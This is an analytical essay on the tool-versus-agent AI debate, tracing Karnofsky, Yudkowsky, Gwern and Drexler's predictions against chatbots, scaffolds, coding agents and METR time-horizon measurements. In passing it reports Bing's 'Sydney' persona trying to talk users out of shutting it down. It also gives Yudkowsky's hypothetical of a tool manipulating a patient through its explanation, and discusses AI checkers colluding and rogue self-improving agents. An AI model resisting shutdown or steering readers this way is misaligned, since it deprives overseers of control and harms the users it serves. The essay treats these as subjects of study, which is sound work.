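# How large language models changed the debate over tool AI and agent AI

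## What did the two sides predict before language models arrived?

A tool AI computes and displays answers or plans and leaves every action to a person, while an agent AI carries out actions itself, choosing each step based on the results of the last. From 2012 onwards, people who took the dangers of advanced AI seriously argued over whether developers would build tools or agents, and how much safer tools would be. The main positions were published before large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, came into wide use. Holden Karnofsky, who worked in philanthropy, expected tools. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, doubted that tools were the natural path or a safe one, and the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that agents would beat tools.

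### Karnofsky's proposal

In 2012 Karnofsky was co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and people kept asking GiveWell to assess the Singularity Institute, a small charity now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. As he understood its staff, they thought that within 20 to 100 years someone might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they meant a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. They expected it to have a utility function, a measure of how good an outcome is, and to reshape the world to make that measure as high as possible. Safety then depended on giving it a utility function in harmony with what humans want.

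In May 2012, Karnofsky explained in a post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, why he would not recommend the charity. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute built its machine, even if it believed it had a proof of safety and had 100 of the world's best-qualified people check the proof. He thought it would be better to build something other than an agent.

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Nothing in the program's design would lead it to trick anyone. Karnofsky wrote that both tools and agents first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given existing data D. For example, A could be a route and P a short journey. A tool then shows a person A, its probable results and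 other actions that scored well, while an agent executes A, in this case by driving the car.

Karnofsky thought that in most or all modern software, programmers could separate the calculation from the execution and display the result instead of acting on it. For example, IBM's Watson answered aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but the same system could list its top candidate answers with a score for each. He also distinguished his idea from an "oracle", which writers at the time usually imagined as an agent locked in a box or an agent whose goal is to answer questions well. A tool AGI would have no goal. Karnofsky coined the term "tool AI", according to the reference entry *Tool AI* on LessWrong, the discussion site where he posted.

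He thought a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work", for two reasons. The first was that practically all existing software could run as a tool, and usually did. The second was an intuition, in which he was not highly confident, that intelligence consists of considering possible actions and scoring them before carrying any out. If so, programmers could always make a system stop after the scoring.

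Karnofsky had already heard objections. Some people told him that a good scoring system would need to collect data, which is itself a kind of action. He replied that a tool takes its data as fixed and can recommend collecting more. It might have a small, safe set of ways to fetch information, and people could give it more freedom as each step proved reliable. Others told him that teams racing for power would build agents because agents get results faster. He did not really dispute this, but answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theory, so the race was a reason for security measures against such people.

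The post therefore makes at least four claims: that a tool AGI is possible, that it is the default, that it is far safer than an agent, and that it would be extraordinarily useful. The second claim, a forecast, is the most vulnerable, because agents could still outcompete tools in the market even if the other three are true.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied on 12 June 2012. He accepted that a tool might turn out to be the best design, but objected that "just show people the plan" sounds simple only because it is in English, and that the difficulties return when someone tries to write the program.

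Karnofsky had once sketched such a program in an exchange with the investor Jaan Tallinn. It ran through all possible actions, predicted the outcome of each, scored each outcome against what the user wanted, and reported the best action. Yudkowsky counted four parts that nobody knew how to build: one that grasps what the user wants, one that predicts consequences, one that plans, and one that explains the plan. The planner cannot try every action, and even Google Maps does not check every route. On hard problems a planner has to search selectively and settle for a good answer, and which answer it finds depends on the details of the search. Yudkowsky gave the example of the Rubik's Cube. After the puzzle appeared, mathematicians and programmers took about 30 years to find an algorithm that solves any position in at most 20 moves, and they did it by inventing new methods and running them on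 a cluster of computers. He argued that an AI that out-planned humanity on problems like that would have to do original computer science and write its own code. Such an AI would have little in common with a route finder, and making it safe would take much the same skills as making an agent safe.

Yudkowsky also argued that a plan shown on a screen can do harm when people can't evaluate it. If the system displays a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein cures cancer, its users may have no way to check how the protein folds, so their approval adds little protection. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, had described a more hopeful case in *Tools versus agents* (2012). Someone asks the AI to prevent human suffering, and it produces one plan to kill everyone and another to cure all diseases, which a person can easily tell apart.

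Requiring the system to explain itself creates a different problem, because the program must then select explanations by their effect on the reader's beliefs. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the patient is certain to die soon, and the patient believes it and commits suicide. The prediction was accurate, and the disease is gone at no cost. Yudkowsky argued that a system whose specification leaves out "execute" can still steer events through the person reading its output, though he did not say that any particular failure was certain.

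Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky's forecast considered only the software people notice. Computers reallocate memory and factory robots move without anyone approving each step, cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. He argued that programs that advise people are a special case, and that human advice usually costs too much or adds too little to be worth waiting for. He also listed prominent AI researchers, including John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Demis Hassabis, none of whom treated tool AI as the obvious answer.

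This is a good rebuttal of "practically all software", but a modest prediction. Yudkowsky denied that tools were the default but didn't say when or how agents would arrive. In *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and his colleague Nate Soares later took the stronger view that AIs "tend to get more driven" as developers train them to be more effective.

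### Karnofsky's change of mind

Four years later Karnofsky was at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organisation, and had become an advocate of funding work on AI risk. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) described how his view had changed. He had long wondered why so few experts seemed worried, and had guessed that they had good reasons they had not bothered to publish. He had thought the tool-agent distinction was a strong candidate for such a reason.

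AI researchers' reactions to *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of AI, influenced him most. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, the longer write-up behind the post, he said he had expected them to ignore or pan the book. They mostly did neither, and he saw none of them answer it with anything like the tool-agent distinction. That made him doubt that the distinction mattered much.

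He also had technical reasons. There was great excitement about reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training adjusts it towards whatever scored well, and he wrote that this framework might make it much easier and faster to build an effective agent than an effective tool. Deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, also seemed to make it extremely hard to see why a program gives the answer it gives, and his 2012 proposal had relied on people being able to read a tool's reasoning. He still saw some potential in the tool approach, but with "a greater risk that this approach will prove infeasible" than he had once believed. So in the 2016 documents he retracted his confidence in the forecast, on the assumption that reinforcement learning would lead to powerful AI. He has since joined Anthropic, a developer of large language models, as a member of technical staff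 (in January 2025, according to LessWrong).

### Gwern's two claims

Other writers turned the case for agents into a positive prediction. Armstrong returned to the subject in *Tools want to become agents* (2014), where he argued that the best plan for reaching a goal makes good use of the resources the AI's owner has, including the AI itself, which is perhaps the most powerful of them. A tool that honestly looks for the best plan may therefore recommend that it be used as an agent.

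Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, published the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* in 2016 and kept expanding it for years. The "want" is figurative. Gwern argued that users, competitors and engineers create pressure to turn tools into agents, because agents have an economic advantage over tools and a separate advantage in intelligence.

The economic claim is that people in the loop slow everything down. Gwern relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering: speeding up one part of a process helps less and less, because the parts left alone come to dominate the total. If human review takes up a share *h* of the original time and the AI's part becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*). Gwern's case is a trading system in which a human overseer accounts for half the delay. The same proportions are easier to follow in minutes:

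| | AI's work | Human review | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 min | 5 min | 10 min | 1× |
| AI ten times faster | 0.5 min | 5 min | 5.5 min | 1.8× |
| AI infinitely fast | 0 min | 5 min | 5 min | 2× |
| AI ten times faster, no review | 0.5 min | 0 min | 0.5 min | 20× |

Even an infinitely fast AI only doubles the overall speed if the reviewer stays. Removing the reviewer also saves a larger share of the time as the AI gets faster. It cuts the total time in half at the start and to an eleventh once the AI is ten times faster.

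Gwern also expected human mistakes to become a problem for tool AI. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, they mainly picked among moves the program suggested. According to Gwern, from around 2007 human errors increasingly decided games, including some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. Gwern added that customers want to arrive without driving more than they want advice about a route.

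The essay says that regulation and the fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs", and predicts that people will prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse. The arithmetic applies in full only where a person must approve each decision before the next can begin. A firm that checks one decision in a hundred, or reads a report at the end of the week, recovers most of the speed and keeps some oversight. The claim therefore supports steady pressure towards less frequent review, but doesn't show that review will disappear.

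The claim about intelligence is more surprising. Gwern argued that agents would be better even at the things tools do, such as predicting and classifying, because a system that chooses its own data, computation and experiments learns more from the same effort. For example, some learning problems amount to finding a boundary, such as the dose at which a drug becomes toxic. If examples are drawn at random, the number needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable error. A learner that picks each example itself can keep halving the range where the boundary might lie, so the number it needs grows only with log(1/ε). For an error of one in a thousand, it needs roughly ten examples, compared with a thousand drawn at random.

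Gwern's main evidence for the value of experiment was AlphaGo, the Go program from Google's DeepMind. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. It then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, reaching positions that no human game had contained. A system that only studies human records also has gaps in its knowledge of situations that people sensibly avoid, and its answers there can be worthless.

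The essay includes what Gwern calls a "trivial proof" that the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool. An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, which makes it a tool, so every strategy open to a tool is also open to an agent. Gwern notes that the proof requires the agent to have enough data to learn when acting does not help, and a long enough horizon for exploration to improve its results. The proof does not show that agents do better than tools, and Gwern grants that a reader could accept it and still think the two equally intelligent.

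The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but it does not show which of them engineers can build first or more cheaply. Gwern called reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" and conceded that agents are harder to implement and can need far more computation to train. The essay also uses "action" so broadly that it counts a neural network's attention mechanism, which directs computation to some parts of the input over others, as a form of agency. Under a more usual definition, such as the "capacity to act upon the world" in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), attention is not an action, and Karnofsky's tool could use it freely and still only display its answer. Only the examples in which a system runs experiments, searches the internet or operates other software count against Karnofsky.

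Gwern questioned whether Google Maps was ever a clear example of tool AI. So many drivers follow its directions that they change the traffic it is predicting, and Google presumably adjusts the product according to how people respond. In 2019, K. Eric Drexler instead described advanced AI as a collection of separate services. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) summarized each service as "mapping inputs to outputs in a specific domain".

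### Language models, chatbots and scaffolds

None of these writers had described the kind of system that came next. A language model computes what is likely to follow a stretch of text. Developers first pretrain it, a long stage in which it learns to predict a fixed body of text, most of it written by people. To make a chatbot, they train it further on examples of dialogue so that it responds to instructions, and then usually apply reinforcement learning based on human ratings. Refusals of dangerous requests come from this last step, as a comment under *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* (2023) explains. A chatbot that only shows its reply fits the definition of tool AI. A scaffold is ordinary software that changes what happens to the reply. If a programmer asks why a test is failing, a chatbot displays an explanation. With a scaffold, the model can write a command, which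 the scaffold runs on a real computer before adding the result to the model's text. The model then writes the next command, and the loop continues until the test passes. In Karnofsky's terms, the scaffold has replaced "display" with "execute", though the model itself may be unchanged.

Engineers say that a model has "tool use" when it can call other software, such as a search engine, a calculator or an email program. Despite the name, tool use is a mark of an agent, since the system takes steps of its own and reacts to the results. However, Karnofsky allowed his tool a few safe, predetermined ways of fetching data, such as calling Google's programming interface. A chatbot that looks something up before answering arguably stays within that allowance, but one that sends an email does not.

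## Chatbots came first and agents followed: did that bear out Karnofsky or Gwern?

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could translate, summarise, answer questions and write short programs, although its developers had trained it only to predict text. Most people first met this kind of system in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. It replied to each request and then did nothing until the user typed again. ChatGPT was therefore a tool by Karnofsky's definition, and it was also the most general AI anyone had built.

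GPT-3's training also counted against Gwern. Gwern's 2016 essay had argued that systems that choose their own data and experiments would become more intelligent than systems that learn from a fixed dataset. GPT-3 learned from a fixed dataset, yet it could do a far wider range of tasks than any agent trained by reinforcement learning. Karnofsky had withdrawn his forecast shortly before the years in which it looked most accurate, partly because he thought reinforcement learning might make agents easier to build.

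Karnofsky was less accurate about how tool AI would work. He imagined a program that scores possible actions and displays the highest-scoring one with its reasons. GPT-3 scores possible next words, and even its developers could not tell by inspecting the model why it gave one answer rather than another.

In a November 2021 LessWrong discussion of how Karnofsky's post had aged, Gwern did not concede, and wrote that GPT-3 and similar models had shown the line between tools and agents to be "slippery and unprincipled". These models learn mostly from text written by people, who make plans and pursue them, so a model that predicts the text well can also imitate someone with a plan. Gwern now thought that agency appears in capable systems by default, and no longer thought that engineers must add it by hand. In the same comment, Gwern cited military drones. Officials had promised that a human would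 always authorise an attack, but within a decade there were reports of a fully autonomous attack in Libya.

The drones are evidence about economic and military pressure and have little to do with language models. Gwern was right that the models gained the ability to act like agents as a by-product of learning to predict. But a model that writes a convincing plan has only displayed it. Karnofsky's distinction between displaying a plan and executing it remained clear enough, though it took surprisingly little work to get models to do the second.

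### The verdicts of April 2023

On 8 April 2023, a little over four months after ChatGPT came out, Ben West asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether anyone could judge the predictions yet. In the replies to his post, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, informed people interpreted the same evidence differently.

JP Addison thought both sides were "fairly wrong". A single system was useful for many more things than the tool camp had expected, but it was also "extremely non-agentic", and Addison had expected such general ability to require agency. He was tempted to call the debate a draw, but when he reread Karnofsky's post, he thought Karnofsky seemed to have predicted the world of 2023 with his narrow point that AI need not be an agent. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed the term "non-agentic". He argued that the models predict humans, who are quite agentic,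 and that "Sydney", the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, had tried to talk users out of shutting it down. Addison answered that this was little agency for an AI that could pass a law school admission test, and that testers at ARC Evals had to coax GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, into even rudimentary steps.

A commenter called RobertM thought the distinction between tool AI and agent AI was confused. In RobertM's view, an AI is useful and dangerous because it can find plans that steer events to a narrow target. RobertM thought it hardly mattered whether developers also gave the AI the means to act, because if they didn't, other people would, "and quickly".

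Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* forecast, was the most definite. He wrote that the default path now led to agents and that it would take coordination not to build them. He said he would be "very wrong and very surprised" if, in five years, the most advanced systems were still "basically autocomplete", unable to take long series of actions without a human or to learn online, and this was not because of an agreement to slow down.

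Addison and Kokotajlo did not really contradict each other, since Addison was describing the systems of the day and still expected agents. How soon agents would come depended on whether the scaffolds that hobbyists were already building could be made to work.

### Why the first agents stalled

The best known of these scaffolds was AutoGPT, which a developer released at the end of March 2023. Suppose a user asks it to find five suppliers of solar panels and write a comparison of their prices. The program then runs a loop:

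1. It sends the goal to the language model, along with a list of available commands, and the model writes a plan and picks a command, such as a web search.
2. The scaffold runs the command.
3. The scaffold adds the search results to the model's text, and the model reads them.
4. The scaffold stores the results in a file or database, because the model can only take in a limited amount of text at once.
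5. The model picks the next command, and the loop repeats until the model declares the task finished.

AutoGPT asked the user to approve each command unless the user switched on a "continuous mode". Changing that one setting therefore turned something close to Karnofsky's tool into an agent.

These programs usually got stuck. They repeated earlier searches or got sidetracked by subtasks. Early mistakes persisted because the scaffold stored them and the model then treated them as facts. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and the agent never repairs an error, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*.

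| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing 20 steps | Task length with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | about 693 steps |

A model that is right 95% of the time makes a good chatbot, because the user notices the occasional bad answer and asks again. In a 20-step loop, the same model fails about two times in three. The table also shows why agents could improve suddenly. Going from 95% to 99% looks like a small gain in a chatbot, but it makes the longest feasible task for an agent five times as long.

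Both assumptions are too simple. A good agent corrects some of its mistakes. If a model that gets each step right 95% of the time corrects half of its mistakes, it finishes a 20-step task 60% of the time instead of 36%. Failures also aren't independent, because some tasks contain a step that a given model can never do.

### What changed from 2024

Developers addressed the problem with reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks. They give the model a task with a checkable result, such as fixing a software project so that a failing test passes. The model attempts it many times, and training adjusts the network to make the series of actions that led to a passing test more likely. Ordinary text mostly records finished work, but these attempts include the model's own mistakes, so it can learn to recover from them.

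In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could use a computer. The scaffold sends the model a picture of the screen, the model returns a mouse movement or some typing, and the scaffold carries this out and sends a new picture. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, which did the same in a web browser and could fill in forms or order groceries. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex came out in the following months. Programming suited agents especially well because tests show immediately whether the last step worked.

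The most widely used measure of this progress comes from METR, the nonprofit that grew out of ARC Evals. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then ran AI agents on the same ones. They defined a model's "50% time horizon" as the time people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and agents usually work several times faster than people. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, largely because models had become more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. In the accompanying post, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR also observed that agents had more trouble stringing steps together than with the skills needed for any single step.

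| Model | METR's estimate published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | November 2026 | about a work week |

The later figures are rough. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. The interval was so wide because the test contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In January she had guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By May, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that no measurement above 16 hours was reliable.

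METR therefore built a harder test, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Most of the test's human times are estimates, since few people can be paid to spend weeks on a test problem. The work-week figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information and gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

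These tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a program can usually check. The new test included some tasks that call for judgment, and the agents did worse on those. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff found none of the evaluations useful, though the newest models came closer than those of a year before. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

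In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that the headline figures are badly misleading. He used data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, he put the time horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap may arise because employees can make vague or impossible requests, which test designers try to avoid. But both companies had every reason to use their agents well, and they still found them unreliable on much of their own work.

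Even so, Kokotajlo's description of failure no longer fits. In METR's tests an agent works through many steps with no human involved until it finishes or runs out of time, so the clauses about autocomplete and long series of actions were false well before his deadline of April 2028. The clause about online learning, which means that a system keeps learning from experience while in use, is less clear. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5*, a post from August 2025, still listed "continuous learning" among the things that might be missing. A scaffold can save notes and show them to the model later, which provides some of the benefit without changing the network. If only a change in the network counts, the clause may still hold. But Kokotajlo would have counted himself very wrong only if all the clauses held together, which was easy to avoid.

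### Gwern's economic claim

By 2023 Gwern was already claiming to have been right. That year a LessWrong commenter wrote that language models showed a surprising lack of agency, which the theorists of AI risk had never predicted. Gwern replied that they showed an enormous amount, and gave examples. Someone had connected GPT-3 to a command line within weeks of its release in June 2020 and tried to make it autonomous. Google's LaMDA model gained access to the live internet not long afterwards, start-ups such as Adept set out to build only agents, and OpenAI gave ChatGPT hundreds of plug-ins and a computer to run code on. Gwern argued that agency made the models more useful and that competition led developers to keep adding it, "exactly as predicted."

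In 2023 this evidence showed that people wanted agents and were trying to build them, but not that agents were better than tools, and mostly they weren't. The commenter replied that the models still had no visible drive to change the world, which is a separate question from whether they could carry out a task.

Gwern's speed argument assumed that the AI's work was good enough to use without review. When an unattended agent fails two times in three, someone has to check every result and redo most of them, so removing the human saves little time. Removing the human became worthwhile once agents became reliable, and the leading companies then turned to agents, as Gwern's essay had predicted. Within about a year of Claude's first computer use, agents were a main product of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

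The economic claim has therefore held up well, although it included no date and took longer to come true than the 2023 comment implied. People still review what agents do, but less often and more selectively. Operator asked for approval before placing an order and handed control back to the user for passwords and payment details, and coding agents commonly ask before running a risky command. Agents are still considerably worse than people at work that needs judgment, so Gwern's own condition for preferring them isn't met there.

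Karnofsky's forecast was less accurate over the same period. Tools came first and were the default form of the most general AI for about four years, but he had expected them to remain the default because a programmer can always stop a system before it acts. Programmers could have stopped at chatbots, but they went on to build agents because customers wanted systems that would complete tasks for them.

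### Did intelligence come from acting?

Gwern's other claim was that agents would be more intelligent than tools because they learn by acting. The computer scientist Boaz Barak gave the best argument against it in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (May 2023). He compared a language model to a forklift, which gives its driver great strength but has no aims of its own. A person can direct the model, and so can an AI agent built on top of it.

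Barak argued that more computation makes a model more intelligent, and that it is hard to find a better use for that computation than predicting a fixed body of data. A model can take trillions of training steps that way, which would be impossible if it had to act and wait for a reward each time. He estimated that prediction accounted for 99.9% of the computation behind a system like GPT-3.5, the model in the first ChatGPT. In his forklift analogy, the training that turned it into a chatbot was a light adapter. He accepted that people could build useful agents, which he saw as a specialised use of intelligence that came from elsewhere, and he did not claim that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits.

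A critic in the comments agreed that training on prediction mostly produces intelligence without agency, but found the point less interesting than Barak did, because the resulting system is easy to turn into an agent, as AutoGPT showed, and competition pushes people to do it. This is a fair reply about the future of AI, but it doesn't challenge Barak's account of where the intelligence comes from.

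The growth of reinforcement learning since 2024 is a better test. If Barak was right, large increases in it should have brought modest gains. In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found something in between. Developers had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning without producing a very large jump, but METR's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. Early in 2026 the post *METR Time Horizons* put the horizon's growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of computing spending and could no longer expand so fast. Tenfold a year means doubling every 3.6 months, so the rate reported in November 2026 shows no slowdown yet.

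This supports Barak on the share of computation, at least up to early 2026, but weakens his picture of a light adapter. A fairly small amount of learning by trial and error did much to turn models that stalled after a dozen steps into agents that can finish days of work. AlphaGo, Gwern's main example, had also learned first by imitation and then by practice.

The gains are uneven, however. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check an answer. A fourth measure, on which the models had no outside tools, showed no similar speed-up, though there was little earlier data to compare it with. The same limit applies to Gwern's argument about learning. A learner that picks its own examples can quickly find the boundary between two categories, but only if it can find out which category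 each example belongs to. A test suite gives that kind of feedback on a program within seconds, but there is no equivalent for choosing a research direction, where the answer may take years and still be disputed.

Gwern's claim that models become more intelligent by learning from their own actions is partly right, since this has happened where such feedback is easy to get. But the claim is about how developers train a system, and Karnofsky was distinguishing tools from agents by how people use them. A model that learned mathematics through millions of its own attempts can still be used as a tool that gives the user a proof and does nothing further.

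## Do today's AI agents fit Drexler's picture of AI services?

Karnofsky and Gwern mostly argued about what a single AI system would do. The engineer K. Eric Drexler thought that a single system was a poor assumption. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described general intelligence as a property of many AI systems taken together, each doing bounded tasks. One might translate documents, another might design circuits, and a third might check the designs for faults. The collection is general because people can use some of its systems to build new ones for tasks that no existing system can do.

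Drexler included agents in this picture, as "a class of service-providing products". A company might sell an agent that runs a warehouse, with a fixed job and budget. But Drexler denied that progress in AI depends on agents, and his main example was AI research. Earlier writers had imagined an agent that rewrites its own code, becomes more intelligent and then rewrites it again. Drexler pointed out that AI research is made up of tasks, such as collecting data and testing designs. Developers can automate these one by one, and each improvement speeds up work on the next, without any system modifying itself.

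Drexler did not think this would prevent dangerous agents. According to Slate Star Codex, he assumed that someone would eventually build a self-improving agent, if only for amusement, and agreed this could go very badly. He hoped that powerful services would exist by then, including some to detect a rogue agent and others to plan how to stop it. A rogue agent would therefore count against his view mainly if it arrived before those services did.

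### Description and advice

Drexler wrote that his model both describes and prescribes. He argued that developers already build AI to perform particular tasks and can continue in this way up to superintelligent levels. He also argued that they should, because people can check and limit a system more easily when its task is bounded. Either claim could be right without the other. Companies might sell services and neglect the checks, or build general agents even though services would be safer. One of Drexler's chapters is titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value". If that is true, developers lose little by following his advice.

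Drexler's description is hard to score because he set no thresholds. Soon after his report came out, readers searched it for bold predictions, and one proposed a test based on a list of difficult jobs, such as lawyer, engineer and chief executive. A job would count as automatable once a public AI service let an equally skilled person do it just as well in under a quarter of the time, or let an untrained person do it about as fast as a specialist. The reader predicted that over 75% of the jobs would qualify within 75% of the time it took to develop a single superhuman AGI. Another reader objected that this could mean a gap of only a few months, which would be much less striking. Nobody can score the test until such an AGI exists.

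### Drexler's concessions

In 2023 Drexler reviewed the report chapter by chapter. He concluded that his model fitted reality "quite well", although language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. AI research was good evidence for his model. Developers were using language models to select training data, write practice dialogues and judge other models' answers, and none of this required a model to rewrite itself. A coding agent that helps to train its successor doesn't rewrite itself either, because the training produces a new network and leaves the agent's own unchanged.

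However, Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and a single language model could provide many. In 2019 he had also argued that a general agent would be more complex than a set of services. He now thought that language models had weakened this argument significantly, but not decisively. General agents looked easier to build than he had expected, and he thought people would probably build them, though he still knew of no persuasive argument that they were more valuable. He also found it "far from reassuring" that a model able to imitate many human characters could just as readily act out the worst kind of agent.

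These concessions weaken the link between his description and his advice. If services were much easier to build than general agents, developers would end up with services whether or not they cared about safety. When the same model can become either with a different scaffold, the outcome depends much more on what developers want.

### One AI or millions?

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett, who still agreed with much of Drexler's report, argued in 2023 that it had left out foundation models, which are large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks with little extra computation. Barnett's impression from the report was that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task, though he allowed that Drexler might not have meant this. Training a new model for each task would make sense while training takes little computation, but it is very wasteful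 when a useful model takes 10²⁵ calculations to train.

Barnett used invented prices to show the difference. In one case, automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion. In the other, building a general model costs $999 billion, and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion.

| Tasks automated | New model for each task | One model, adapted to each task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
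| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

When each task needs its own model, automation spreads slowly from the most profitable tasks to the least. With a general model, very little automation happens until someone has paid to train it, and then almost every task becomes cheap to automate. Only a few firms can afford to train such a model, and any flaw in it may carry over to all the products built on it. Barnett still expected some specialisation, because a small model that only translates costs less to run than one that can manage a company.

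This amends Drexler's model without refuting it. Drexler distinguished between what a system knows and what it is for, and he argued in one chapter that "broad world knowledge can support safe task performance". His model also never required many developers. A reader of Barnett's critique remembered Drexler saying he could easily imagine the whole collection of services on one floor of DeepMind's building.

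Barnett credited Drexler with foreseeing millions of AIs where others had expected one huge system that acts as a unit. A commenter, apparently Daniel Kokotajlo, disagreed and thought a scenario Yudkowsky sketched in 2017 was more prophetic. The commenter pointed out that everyone had expected an AI to copy itself, so the number of copies is not evidence for either view, but differences between them would be. The copies of GPT-4 had the same values and memories, there were no factions among them, and the system was not modular. By these four tests, GPT-4 was much closer to one AI than to an economy of services.

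Barnett replied that a copy's values depend partly on its prompt, the instructions it receives. Nobody had yet watched groups of GPT-4 copies work together, so the claim about factions was speculation. He also thought a general model could still lead to modular systems, just as firms divide work among human assistants who can each do many kinds of work. He considered GPT-4 "just a bounded service" because it did not coordinate with its copies to pursue long-term goals. The commenter answered that this reflected how OpenAI had chosen to sell it, and that companies were moving towards agents.

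Kokotajlo has made the same argument since. In an October 2025 interview, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* (Rodriguez, 2025), he imagined up to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. He counted this as "basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything.

The dispute matters for safety because Drexler's proposals rely on AI systems checking one another. He argued that people can prevent collusion by giving systems different knowledge and roles and making them compete to find faults in each other's work. But a checker that is a copy of the system it checks may miss the same faults. Another reader gave the example of an army controlled by AI, where a bug in a single model used throughout could cause a coup, but several unrelated models would be unlikely to fail in the same way at once.

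### A lead model and its sub-agents

There is now more evidence about groups of models. In June 2025 the company described the system behind Claude's Research feature in Anthropic's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System*. Suppose a user asks how ten countries regulate drones. Based on the steps in Aktagon's summary of the same title (2026), the system would work as follows:

1. A lead model analyses the request and makes a plan.
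2. It starts several sub-agents and gives each one part of the question, such as two of the countries.
3. The sub-agents search at the same time. Each has its own context window, the text that a model can take in at once, and sends a condensed version of its findings to the lead.
4. The lead combines the findings and decides whether to order more research.
5. A separate citation agent attributes the claims to their sources.

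In Anthropic's internal tests, a team of Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did 90.2% better on research tasks than Opus 4 alone, according to ZenML's *Building production multi-agent research systems with Claude*. The system used about 15 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as an ordinary chat. The four tests from 2023 give a mixed result.

| Test of a single AI | Claude's Research feature | Favours |
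|---|---|---|
| Same values | Two models from one developer, with different instructions | The critic |
| Same memories | Copies of a model share what they learned in training, but each sub-agent reads documents the others do not see | Neither |
| No factions | All the sub-agents work for one lead | The critic, weakly |
| No modularity | Separate roles for planning, searching and citing | Drexler |

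The result on factions is weak because a sub-agent that exists only to answer one question has little to compete for. Drexler's success in predicting modularity also needs qualifying, because the modules are general models with different instructions, and the division of labour seems to owe little to specialised skill. Aktagon reports that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance on tests of web browsing, which suggests that the team did better largely because several context windows let it read and write more. In *Anthropic*, a note on the company's post, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he had doubted the value of such teams until then, since one careful prompt to a leading model was usually enough.

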